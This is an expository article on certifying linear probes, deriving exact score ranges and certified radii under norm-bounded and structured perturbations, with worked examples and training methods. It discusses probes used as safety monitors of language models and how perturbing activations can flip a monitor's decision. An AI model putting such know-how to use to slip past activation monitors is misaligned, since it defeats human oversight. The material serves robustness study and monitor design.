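# Certified bounds on a linear probe's output under bounded input perturbation

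## What a linear probe computes and what a certificate says about it

A linear probe turns a vector into a single number, called the score, by multiplying each coordinate by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. The score is s(h) = w·h + b, where h is the vector, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, or offset, and w·h is the dot product w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …. The sign of the score usually determines a yes-or-no decision. Researchers use linear probes to find out what information a neural network holds at some point in its computation, and AI companies use them to monitor language models with little compute. In both uses, it matters how the score changes when the vector changes slightly. A certificate is a proof that no change below a given size reverses the decision. For a linear probe, we can prove this whenever it is true, because we can calculate the range of possible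 scores exactly.

A probe with three weights illustrates most of the mathematics. Let the weights be w = (2, −1, 0.5), the offset b = −1 and the vector h = (1, 0.5, 2). The three coordinates contribute 2, −0.5 and 1, which sum to 2.5, and adding the offset gives a score of s = 1.5. The probe flags the input because the score is above zero. The margin is the absolute value of the score, which here is also 1.5.

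### Scores, probabilities and thresholds

Many probes convert the raw score to a probability with the logistic sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score of zero becomes 0.5, and the example's 1.5 becomes about 0.82. Because the sigmoid is increasing, a score that stays between L and U gives a probability that stays between σ(L) and σ(U), so it is enough to study the score.

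Any alarm threshold can be moved to zero by adjusting b. If an operator wants an alarm only when the probability exceeds 0.9, the score must exceed ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 from b moves this threshold to zero. The example vector would then no longer set off the alarm. In practice, the threshold is chosen using data. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, chose a threshold at which their probe flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, instead minimised a weighted mix of false alarms and misses, with false alarms on ordinary traffic given the most weight.

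The vectors that score exactly zero form a hyperplane, which in three dimensions is a flat plane, and w is perpendicular to it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares this flat boundary with the curved boundary of a probe that first passes h through a nonlinear layer. Exact bounds are easy to compute for the linear probe because its boundary is flat.

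### Where the vector comes from

The formula is the same whatever h describes. Sometimes h holds raw features, such as pixel values or blood test results, but today it more often holds hidden activations, the numbers a neural network computes at an intermediate layer.

The practice goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each of many layers of an image-recognition network without letting the classifiers influence the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used network at the time, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the deepest layer they listed. Deeper layers cannot contain more information about the image than the layers before them, but the network gradually puts that information into a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Their probes computed one score for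 each class of object. With only two classes, this is equivalent to computing a single score, the difference between the two, and applying a sigmoid to it.

Probes are attractive for language models mostly because they require little extra computation. The model already computes its activations for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a probe adds little more than a dot product. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe reading all 46 layers of a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate small language model as the monitor would take about 8 billion.

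A system built at Anthropic uses a linear probe to screen every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful content. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier that uses more compute. In a month-long trial on real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. Kramár and colleagues report that Google also runs probes in Gemini.

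Production probes often compute slightly more than one dot product. Averaging the scores of several tokens keeps the probe linear, since the average of w·h over those tokens equals the dot product of w and the average vector. Other designs are nonlinear. For example, the probe that Alfano and colleagues built for Reflection AI in 2026 is a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from token to token. Its last step is a weighted sum plus a constant, followed by a sigmoid, so the exact bounds hold for that step taken alone, but they do not cover the recurrent part that feeds it.

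### Perturbations and their size

If h changes to h + δ, the score becomes w·(h + δ) + b, which equals s(h) + w·δ. The shift w·δ depends only on the weights and the change. With δ = (−0.3, 0.4, 0), the example's score shifts by −0.6 − 0.4 = −1, from 1.5 to 0.5, and the probe still flags the input.

If δ may be anything, the score may be anything (unless all the weights are zero). A guarantee therefore has to begin with a perturbation set, the set of changes that it covers. The usual choice is every δ whose norm, a measure of size, is at most some number ε. Three norms do most of the work:

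| Norm | Definition | Size of δ = (−0.3, 0.4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute values of the coordinates | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | ordinary Euclidean length, the root of the sum of squares | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute value of any coordinate | 0.4 |

An ℓ∞ limit lets every coordinate change by up to ε at the same time, which suits errors that affect all coordinates alike. An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes at ε, so a perturbation can change one coordinate by the full ε or many coordinates by smaller amounts. An ℓ2 limit lies in between and treats all directions alike.

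The choice of norm matters much more in a language model, where each layer has thousands of coordinates, than it does in three dimensions. If each of 4,096 coordinates moves by 0.01, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01, an ℓ2 norm of 0.64 and an ℓ1 norm of about 41. A claim of robustness "up to 0.1" is therefore meaningless without a stated norm.

Choosing ε also requires evidence, because the bound can be computed for any value. A small ε can exclude the effects of ordinary events. For example, measurements in *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) show that one typing error typically moves a language model's activation at that token by well over half the vector's length.

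### What counts as a certificate

A certificate is a proof that covers every δ in the perturbation set. It can establish that the score stays between two stated limits, or that the decision stays the same. If it proves that the decision cannot change under any perturbation up to a given size, that size is a certified radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, distinguish two tasks that many writers conflate. A verifier receives a classifier, an input and a value of ε, and either establishes that the decision is safe up to ε or returns "unknown". A certification program receives only the classifier and the input, and returns a radius. In principle, a verifier can be used to find a radius by bisection, trying a larger ε after each success and a smaller one after each "unknown". This works properly only if the verifier never returns "unknown" when the decision is safe.

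A certification method must at least be sound, meaning that it never certifies something false. For a certified radius R, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, require every vector within distance R of the input to receive the same class as the input. Soundness alone doesn't make a certificate useful. A radius of zero is always sound, and so is the statement that the example's score stays between −100 and 100 when no coordinate moves by more than 0.1.

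A method is complete if it does not miss guarantees that hold. Jin and colleagues call a radius complete if any larger radius would include a vector with a different class. For Brau and colleagues, a complete verifier produces a counterexample whenever the decision is not safe. A limit on a score is correspondingly called exact, or tight, if some allowed perturbation brings the score to that limit or arbitrarily close to it, so no better proof could tighten the limit.

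A linear probe's certified radius is the margin divided by a suitable norm of w, and in real-number arithmetic this radius is both sound and complete. Deep networks are much harder to certify. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that complete verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method has a running time that stays manageable as such networks grow. Practical methods for deep networks therefore tend to report a radius that is sound but may be too small. The shortfall is hard to measure because, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes, an incomplete verifier cannot detect all the robust inputs. Other methods rely on random sampling, and their radii are sound only with high probability.

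### A failed attack is weaker evidence

Attacking a probe means searching the perturbation set for a change that flips its decision, and it takes less work than certifying the probe. A successful attack proves that such a change exists, but a failed one doesn't rule it out, because the search may have missed it.

Testing one coordinate at a time can miss a perturbation that changes the decision, even for the three-coordinate probe. Suppose each coordinate can move by up to 0.5. Lowering the first by 0.5 reduces the score from 1.5 to 0.5, raising the second by 0.5 reduces it to 1.0, and lowering the third by 0.5 reduces it to 1.25. The opposite moves raise the score. The input stays flagged in all six tests, so a tester might conclude that the decision is safe. But δ = (−0.5, 0.5, −0.1) obeys the same limit and reduces the score to −0.05, so the probe no longer flags the input.

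Random trials get worse at finding the most damaging change as the dimension grows. In 4,096 dimensions, a randomly chosen direction is almost at right angles to w, and a step in that direction typically moves the score about one sixty-fourth as far as a step of the same Euclidean length along w. Even a great many random trials can therefore miss the worst change by a wide margin. An attacker who knows w can move the input directly toward a linear probe's boundary, but with deep networks even a well-informed attacker has to search. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a defence withstands the known attacks and then fails against stronger or merely better-tuned ones. A certificate holds whatever the attacker's method, as long as the change stays inside the set.

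An estimate of the radius is not a certificate either. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that the CLEVER score, a quickly computed estimate of how far an input lies from the nearest boundary, is useful for comparing models but does not certify them.

Attacks are still worth running alongside certificates because they bound the true radius from above. The flip just found has an ℓ∞ size of 0.5, so any certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 or more for this input is wrong. If the largest certified radius equals the size of the smallest successful attack, that value is the exact radius.

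### Movement, flips and correctness

How far the score can move, whether the decision can flip, and whether the original decision was correct are separate questions that are easy to confuse.

If all possible scores lie on the same side of the threshold, no allowed perturbation can flip the probe's decision. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, describes how verifiers for deep networks use this fact. They compute a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case margin. The result is "verified" if the lower bound is positive and "not verified" if the upper bound is zero or less. Otherwise, it remains undecided until the verifier finds tighter bounds. When the bounds are exact, they coincide and no case is undecided.

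The reverse inference does not work, because knowing only that the decision cannot flip is not enough to determine how much the score can move. Sometimes that movement matters by itself. In the Anthropic system, the final score of an exchange that reaches the second classifier is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. A drop of 1 in the probe's score then lowers the final score by 0.55 if the classifier's score stays the same, even when the probe's decision doesn't change. The bound on the score and the certificate for the decision should also be kept apart because recalibrating a probe's threshold changes the margin, and therefore the certified radius, but not how much the score can move. Raising the example's threshold from 0 to 2.2 cuts its margin from 1.5 to 0.7 and puts the vector on the other side of the boundary. Recalibration is likely to be common, given that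 *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another.

A certificate does not show that the probe's decision is correct, because it is calculated from w, b, h and the perturbation set, without the true label. As Brau and colleagues put it, if a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees only that it remains confidently wrong nearby. This can happen with language-model probes. On one independent set of prompts, the probes in the same study of thresholds flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A large certified radius around one of those prompts would prove only that the probe still flags it under any perturbation within that radius.

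Checking whether certified predictions are also correct requires labelled test data. The standard measure is certified robust accuracy at a chosen ε, which is the share of test inputs that are classified correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. A linear probe can score badly even though all its radii are exact, either because it misclassifies many inputs or because its margins are so small that few radii reach ε.

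## The exact range of the score when the perturbation has limited norm

A change δ in the input shifts the score s by exactly w·δ. If the norm of δ is at most ε, the score can take every value from s − ε‖w‖* to s + ε‖w‖*, and no others. Here ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights, which Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, define as the largest value of w·δ over all δ of norm at most one. Therefore, no perturbation with norm less than |s|/‖w‖* can flip the decision.

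### Deriving the range

The limits follow almost directly from the definition. Any nonzero δ is its own norm multiplied by a vector of norm one, and the dot product of w with a vector of norm one is at most ‖w‖*. So w·δ ≤ ‖w‖*‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖w‖*. The same argument applied to −δ gives w·δ ≥ −ε‖w‖*. For the usual norms, Hölder's inequality supplies the dual norm explicitly. An ℓ∞ limit on δ goes with the ℓ1 norm of w, an ℓ1 limit goes with the ℓ∞ norm, and an ℓ2 limit goes with the ℓ2 norm. (In general, ℓp goes with ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.)

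To show that the limits are exact, it is enough to find a δ that reaches them.

Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, coordinate i can add at most ε|wᵢ| to the score, so all the coordinates together can add at most ε‖w‖₁. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reaches this maximum by moving every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, δᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ).

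The dot product w·δ equals the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, it is largest when δ = εw/‖w‖2, which points along w and raises the score by ε‖w‖2.

An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates at ε. A unit of change affects the score most at the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, so the score rises most when the entire change is made there. The maximum increase is ε times that absolute weight, or ε‖w‖∞.

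Reversing the sign of each δ lowers the score by the same amount. Shrinking a perturbation gradually to zero and then growing it in the opposite direction takes the score through every value in between, so the range has no gaps and, in real-number arithmetic, is exact. For the example probe, with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and a score of 1.5, a limit of ε = 0.3 gives:

| Limit on δ | Dual norm of w | δ that lowers the score most | Range of the score | Certified radius |
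|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3.5 | (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3) | [0.45, 2.55] | 0.429 |
| ℓ2 | 2.291 | (−0.262, 0.131, −0.065) | [0.81, 2.19] | 0.655 |
| ℓ1 | 2 | (−0.3, 0, 0) | [0.90, 2.10] | 0.75 |

The last column gives the radius, which is the smallest ε at which the range includes zero. The score s can move by up to ε‖w‖* in either direction, so it can reach zero once ε‖w‖* equals |s|, and the radius is |s|/‖w‖*. The attack found earlier, (−0.5, 0.5, −0.1), had an ℓ∞ size of 0.5, and the formula shows that a smaller one exists. Moving each coordinate by 0.43 in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by 1.505, just enough to flip the decision.

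A perturbation whose norm equals the radius can bring the score to exactly zero, and whether that counts as a flip depends on how the probe classifies a score of zero. The example probe flags only scores above zero, so its guarantee covers perturbations strictly smaller than the radius. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) states the ℓ2 case in the same way. The radius is the Euclidean distance from the input to the boundary, no shorter perturbation can change the prediction, and some slightly longer one always does.

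The certificate takes very little computation. The dual norm depends only on the weights, so an operator can calculate it once and then find each new input's radius with a single division.

### The range of the probability

If the probe reports a probability, applying the sigmoid to both ends of the score range gives the range of the probability. The ℓ∞ range [0.45, 2.55] becomes [0.61, 0.93], around an unperturbed value of 0.82. These limits are still exact, because the δ that gives the lowest score also gives the lowest probability, and the same holds for the highest. The range is no longer symmetric, because the sigmoid flattens as it approaches 1. The probability can fall by 0.21 but rise by only 0.11.

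The same calculation works for any alarm threshold. If the threshold is a probability of 0.9, the unflagged example has a margin of 0.7 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.7/3.5 = 0.2, so a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.3 could set off the alarm.

### Probes with several classes

A probe with several classes has a weight vector and an offset for each class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. If class i has the highest score, s_i, it stays ahead of a rival j as long as s_i − s_j is positive. This difference is the score of a linear probe with weights w_i − w_j and offset b_i − b_j. Jin and colleagues use it to find the direction of the most effective attack from one class to another. The difference also gives the certified radius, the smallest value of (s_i − s_j)/‖w_i − w_j‖* over all rivals j.

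The class with the second-highest score isn't always the one that sets the radius. Take the same vector h = (1, 0.5, 2) and three classes:

| Class | Weights | Offset | Score | Lead of A | ℓ1 norm of the weight difference from A | ℓ∞ radius against this rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1, 0.5) | −1 | 1.5 | | | |
| B | (1.5, −1, 0.5) | −1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | (−1, 1, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5 | 0.2 |

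Class B's score is close to A's, but their weights are so similar that most perturbations move both scores together. Class C's score is further below A's, but a much smaller perturbation can make the two equal. The perturbation (−0.2, 0.2, 0) lowers A to 0.9 and raises C to 0.9, so the radius is 0.2.

Bounding each score separately would give a much weaker certificate. The lowest possible score of A equals the highest possible score of B at ε = 0.077, so a method that compared these two bounds could not certify anything beyond that point. But the two extremes do not occur together, because the perturbation that lowers A most also lowers B. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that there is usually no single perturbation that aligns with the weight vectors of all the classes.

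### What changes the radius

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the radius unchanged, because the margin and the dual norm scale by the same factor. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, use this fact to correct a common intuition that small weights are safer in themselves. The rescaled probes all have the same decision boundary, and the size of w matters only during training, where it changes how each example affects the loss. Multiplying the weights and offset by ten does make the range of the score ten times wider, so the widths of two probes' ranges are a poor guide to which is more robust.

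The scale of h also matters because the radius is in the same units as h. When the offset is zero, the ℓ2 radius equals the length of h times the absolute cosine of the angle between h and w, so it cannot exceed the length of h.

A probe's radii can also be needlessly small because it puts large weights on directions in which the data barely vary. Suppose the example vectors had a fourth coordinate that was always zero, and the probe gave it a weight of 10. The scores and accuracy on real data would stay the same, but the ℓ2 norm of w would rise from 2.29 to 10.26. The ℓ2 radius would therefore fall from 0.655 to 0.146, and the ℓ∞ radius would fall from 0.429 to 0.111.

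Tanay and Griffin (2016) call this tilting the boundary in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They show that it can bring the boundary arbitrarily close to the data while changing few classifications, provided that the data vary little in the direction of the tilt. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) demonstrates the effect on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The outermost pixels are always blank. Adding weight to these pixels left a classifier's performance on 3s and 7s unchanged but made it increasingly vulnerable to small changes in them.

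The boundary can tilt unintentionally. Galloway and colleagues argue that a classifier trained without any penalty on its weights fits accidental features of the training data, which leaves the boundary close to the examples. This can be detected from the radius but not from test accuracy. How much the smaller radius matters depends on whether real perturbations can move the vector in the directions of those features. Using a full norm ball assumes that they can.

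### Small changes in many coordinates

The choice between an ℓ∞ and an ℓ2 limit can matter more as the number of coordinates d grows, because the ℓ1 norm of w is between 1 and √d times its ℓ2 norm. The upper limit holds because ‖w‖1 is the dot product of w with the vector of its signs, which has length at most √d, so the dot product is at most √d‖w‖2. The ratio of the norms is √d when all the weights have the same absolute value, and 1 when the probe uses only one coordinate. In the three-dimensional example the ratio is 1.53, out of a possible 1.73.

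For a 4,096-dimensional activation, √d is 64, so a probe with an ℓ2 radius of 1 could have an ℓ∞ radius anywhere from 1/64 (about 0.016) to 1. If the weights look like draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the ℓ2 radius is about 51 times the ℓ∞ radius, which is then about 0.02. Dividing an ℓ2 radius by 64 always gives a sound ℓ∞ radius, but the exact one can be computed from the sum of the absolute weights.

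Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, a perturbation can shift the score by at most ε‖w‖1. If every coordinate instead moves up or down by ε at random, the score typically shifts by about ε‖w‖2, which is smaller by a factor of ‖w‖1/‖w‖2.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from similar arithmetic that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to make a classifier fragile. If the average absolute weight is m, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation shifts the score by εmd, which grows with d even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. They trained a logistic regression model, a linear classifier followed by a sigmoid, to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its full range.

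Tanay and Griffin dispute that dimension is the cause. They enlarged the MNIST images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. The step needed to make the classifier misclassify 99% of the test digits grew from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the side of the image. Enlarging an image in effect copies each pixel about 51 times, which multiplies the margin by 51 but the ℓ2 norm of the weights by only √51, or about 7. The radius formula therefore predicts that the ℓ2 radius will also grow by a factor of about 7, from 4.6 to 33.

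They also constructed a problem with 10,000 pixels and no fragility. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. Their classifier learned weights near zero on the left and near 1 on the right. With 5,000 weights of exactly 1 and the threshold halfway between the classes, the margin is 2,500 and ‖w‖1 is 5,000. The ℓ∞ radius is then 0.5, half the range of a pixel, and it would be the same with a million pixels.

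Tanay and Griffin have the stronger argument about the effect of dimension alone. Extra coordinates increase ‖w‖1, but they reduce the radius only if the margin doesn't grow in proportion. Goodfellow and colleagues are right about the size of the worst-case shift, so the bound for a wide activation should use the ℓ1 norm of the actual weights, not a guess based on how many there are.

### Training a probe against the worst case

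The formula for the worst case makes it possible to train a probe directly for a large radius. Each training example has a label y of +1 or −1, so y·s is positive when the decision is correct. Logistic regression, a common way to fit a probe, chooses w and b to minimise the sum of ln(1 + e^(−y·s)) over the training examples. This loss increases as y·s falls, so the worst perturbation is the one that lowers y·s the most. The reduction is a dot product between the perturbation and −y·w, and its maximum is ε‖w‖*, so the worst-case loss of an example is ln(1 + e^(−y·s + ε‖w‖*)). *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) derives this for every ℓp norm. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that, for any convex loss, the worst case lies at one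 of the two ends of the score's range.

If the example vector has the label +1, its loss is 0.20 without perturbation and 0.49 in the worst case under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. A worst-case loss below ln 2, about 0.69, means the probe classifies the example correctly with a certified radius above ε.

Worst-case training is hard for deep networks because each step requires a search for a damaging perturbation. A linear probe needs no such search, and its training problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, built solvers that exploit this. In a regression predicting traits of 504 wheat lines from their whole genomes, their solver finished in under five minutes, while a general-purpose convex solver had not finished after a day.

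The term ε‖w‖* in the worst-case loss penalises large weights, much like an ordinary penalty λ‖w‖ added to the usual loss, where λ is a constant. The ordinary penalty has constant strength, but ε‖w‖* is inside the loss, so its strength varies between examples. For each example, the strength is ε times σ(ε‖w‖* − y·s), where σ is the sigmoid. For the example vector, this is 39% of the maximum, ε. It falls below 1% of ε once y·s exceeds ε‖w‖* by 5, and it approaches ε for examples that the probe gets badly wrong.

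Goodfellow and colleagues saw this fading as an advantage, because an ordinary penalty keeps shrinking the weights even when every margin is ample. In their experiments with a small neural network on MNIST, worst-case training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an ordinary ℓ1 penalty on the first layer, even with a coefficient of 0.0025, left the network with more than 5% error on its training data. The formula printed in their paper multiplies the penalty by the label, which would reward large weights on examples labelled −1. Galloway and colleagues give the corrected version.

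Galloway and colleagues dispute that the penalty fades in practice. When they trained logistic regression on images of 3s and 7s with ε = 0.25, the penalty stayed active and drove most of the weights towards zero. The classifier was about 96% accurate on ordinary test images and 71% accurate under the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε.

The two accounts are consistent, as rescaling the weights shows. Doubling w and b doubles y·s − ε‖w‖*. If that quantity is positive for every training example, larger weights push all the losses towards zero and the penalty fades. If it is negative for some examples, larger weights increase their losses and the penalty remains. The penalty can therefore fade only if some linear classifier gives every training example a radius above ε. The 71% figure suggests that no linear classifier does this for 3s and 7s at ε = 0.25.

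Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, analyse the case in which such a classifier exists. Ordinary logistic regression, trained by gradient descent, gradually turns w towards the direction that maximises the smallest ℓ2 radius in the training set. They prove that worst-case training under an ℓ∞ limit converges to a different direction, which maximises the smallest value of y·s − ε‖w‖1 among weight vectors of length one. This holds for any constant step size, but convergence is very slow. The error after t steps is of the order of ln ln t/ln t, and this ratio is still 0.19 after a million steps.

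One of their datasets has two examples, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both labelled +1, with ε = 0.25 and no offset. Ordinary training tends towards weights proportional to (2, 1), while worst-case training tends towards (1, 0) because a perturbation of 0.25 can reduce the first example's second coordinate to zero. This change of direction raises the smallest ℓ∞ radius from 0.417 to 0.5 but lowers the smallest ℓ2 radius from 0.559 to 0.5.

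Training against attacks in one norm can thus reduce robustness to attacks in another, and Galloway and colleagues found a severe case. Their ℓ∞-trained classifier had concentrated its weight on a few pixels, and setting a small number of those to full brightness reduced its accuracy to chance. A classifier trained with no defence withstood this attack, though not the ℓ∞ one. A classifier with an ordinary ℓ2 penalty was reasonably robust to both, but misclassified 59% of the images under the ℓ∞ attack.

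In regression, penalties inside and outside the loss can lead to nearly the same weights. On data from 442 diabetes patients, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) found that ℓ∞ worst-case training gave almost the same coefficients as the lasso, which adds an ℓ1 penalty to the loss. The two methods differ when there are more weights than training examples, as often happens with wide activations. Worst-case training then fits the data exactly for every ε below a certain threshold, using the weights with the smallest dual norm of all the weights that do so. The lasso only approaches such a fit as its penalty shrinks to zero.

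Xu and colleagues showed that an ordinary penalty also has an exact worst-case meaning for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that minimise the hinge loss, max(1 − y·s, 0). This loss rises by one unit for every unit that y·s falls below 1. Suppose an adversary can perturb any of the training examples, the norms of the perturbations can total at most c, and no linear classifier can separate the two classes. Then, whatever the weights, at least one example is on the wrong side of the boundary. Using the whole allowance c on that example raises the total loss by c‖w‖*, and no other division raises it more. The worst-case loss is therefore the usual loss plus c‖w‖*, with the penalty outside the max.

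Xu and colleagues consider a separate perturbation budget for each example too pessimistic for ordinary noise, which is unlikely to affect every example in the worst way at once. But a certified radius applies to one input at a time and allows each input the full ε, so it corresponds to the penalty inside the loss.

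## Perturbation sets other than a full norm ball

For any set of allowed changes δ, including a norm ball, the exact range of the score follows from the set's support function M(w), which is the largest value of w·δ over the set. The highest possible score is s + M(w). The lowest is s − M(−w), because lowering the score as far as possible means moving as far as possible in the direction of −w. For a norm ball of size ε, M(w) = ε‖w‖*.

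The set does not have to be convex. If we average several allowed changes, the shift in the score is the average of their shifts, which cannot exceed the largest one. Adding all such averages to the set therefore leaves M unchanged and often makes the maximum easier to compute.

Finding M is a standard step in robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must remain valid for every value of an uncertain quantity in a given set. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, report that for linear functions the problem is tractable for most sets of practical interest. For quadratic functions, it is NP-hard if the set is an intersection of ellipsoids. The support function also appears in training. Xu and colleagues proved their result on support vector machines for a general class of sets, with M(w) replacing the dual-norm penalty.

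### Separate limits for each coordinate

Suppose coordinate i can change by at most εᵢ in either direction. The largest contributions add up, as they do under a single ℓ∞ limit, so M(w) is the sum of εᵢ|wᵢ|. The example probe has w = (2, −1, 0.5) and a score of 1.5. Limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 contribute 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score stays in [0.3, 2.7]. A single limit of 1 for every coordinate would widen the range to [−2, 5], and the score would no longer be certified positive.

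Setting a separate limit for each coordinate suits features measured in different units, but the resulting box still allows every coordinate to reach its limit at once. *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (2022) calls the box the most conservative of the usual sets because it ignores correlation between the parameters.

Some vectors also have a valid range, such as pixels, which cannot be darker than black. Suppose each coordinate of h = (1, 0.5, 2) must stay between 0 and 2 and can change by at most 0.4. The third coordinate is at its maximum, so it can fall but not rise. The score's range is then [0.1, 2.7], compared with [0.1, 2.9] without the valid range. Only the upper limit improves, so M(w) and M(−w) need separate calculations here.

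Under an ℓ1 limit, a valid range also changes which perturbation is worst. Croce and Hein (2021) prove in *Mind the Box* that the worst perturbation moves the coordinate with the largest absolute weight to the end of its range, then the coordinate with the next largest, and so on until it reaches the ℓ1 limit. With an ℓ1 limit of 1.5, the example's first coordinate falls by 1, to zero, and the second rises by the remaining 0.5. The score drops by 2.5, compared with 3 without the valid range. For an image with random pixel values and an ℓ1 limit of 12, the limit used in the paper's experiments, the worst perturbation changes more than 24 coordinates on average.

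A certificate that ignores the valid input range is still sound, since it covers more changes than can occur. But an attack that mishandles the range can make a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein found that earlier ℓ1 attacks did this, because they handled the range only approximately and missed damaging perturbations.

### Changes to only a few coordinates

If at most k coordinates can change, M(w) is the sum of the k largest values of εᵢ|wᵢ|. With the same limit ε on every coordinate, M(w) for the example's weights is 2ε when one coordinate can change, 3ε when two can and 3.5ε when all three can. The corresponding certified radii are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.429.

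If ε limits the ℓ2 norm of the whole change, M(w) is ε times the ℓ2 norm of the k largest weights. *Sparse Prediction with the k-Support Norm* (2012) derives this formula. In the example, M(w) is 2.236ε when two coordinates can change, almost as much as the 2.291ε when all three can.

Coordinates can also change in groups. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) limits the number of pixels that change, and each pixel has three colour values. To bound the change in a linear probe's output when at most k pixels change, we add up the largest contributions that each pixel's three values can make, then add up the k largest totals.

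Sparse sets suit faults such as a few broken sensors or corrupted memory cells. They describe text edits poorly, because an edit usually changes nearly every coordinate of an activation. A guarantee against sparse changes can still limit the risk from random errors in every coordinate. Bertsimas and colleagues report a theorem for errors that are independent across n coordinates and symmetric around zero. If no change to k coordinates within their limits can flip the decision, then random errors in all n coordinates flip it with probability at most e^(−k²/2n). For n = 4,096 and k = 192, this is 1.1%. Errors in neighbouring parts of a network are unlikely to be independent, though, as the theorem requires.

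### Ellipsoids and subspaces

An ellipsoid can represent correlated changes. It contains every δ with δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ ε², where Σ is a covariance matrix. Substituting u = Σ^(−1/2)δ turns the ellipsoid into the ball ‖u‖2 ≤ ε and the shift w·δ into (Σ^(1/2)w)·u. The maximum shift is ε times the length of Σ^(1/2)w, so M(w) = ε√(wᵀΣw). Bertsimas and colleagues give the version for any norm. If ‖Aδ‖ ≤ ε for an invertible matrix A, then M(w) = ε‖(Aᵀ)⁻¹w‖*.

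Suppose the changes in the example's three coordinates have standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The result depends on how the first two changes are correlated:

| Correlation of the first two changes | √(wᵀΣw) | Range of the score at ε = 1 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | [0.69, 2.31] | 1.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | [0.92, 2.08] | 2.57 |
| −0.8 | 0.99 | [0.51, 2.49] | 1.52 |

The first two weights have opposite signs, so changes in the same direction partly cancel and changes in opposite directions add up. A box with limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 gives a shift of 1.4 in all three cases.

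If Σ is the covariance matrix of the perturbations that really occur, √(wᵀΣw) is the standard deviation of the shift in the score, and the certified radius is the number of standard deviations between the score and the threshold. Bertsimas and colleagues show that if the decision is safe throughout the ellipsoid of size ε, a random perturbation with mean zero and covariance Σ flips it with probability at most 1/(1 + ε²), whatever its distribution. For a radius of 1.85, this bound is a weak 23%. If the shift is normally distributed, the true probability is about 3%.

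Sometimes the perturbation δ must stay within a subspace, such as a plane. Only the projection of w onto the subspace then affects how much the probe's output changes, because the rest of w is perpendicular to every allowed δ. Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, M(w) is therefore ε times the length of that projection. For example, if the first two coordinates must always change by the same amount, the projection of w is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.866, so the certified radius rises from 0.655 to 1.73.

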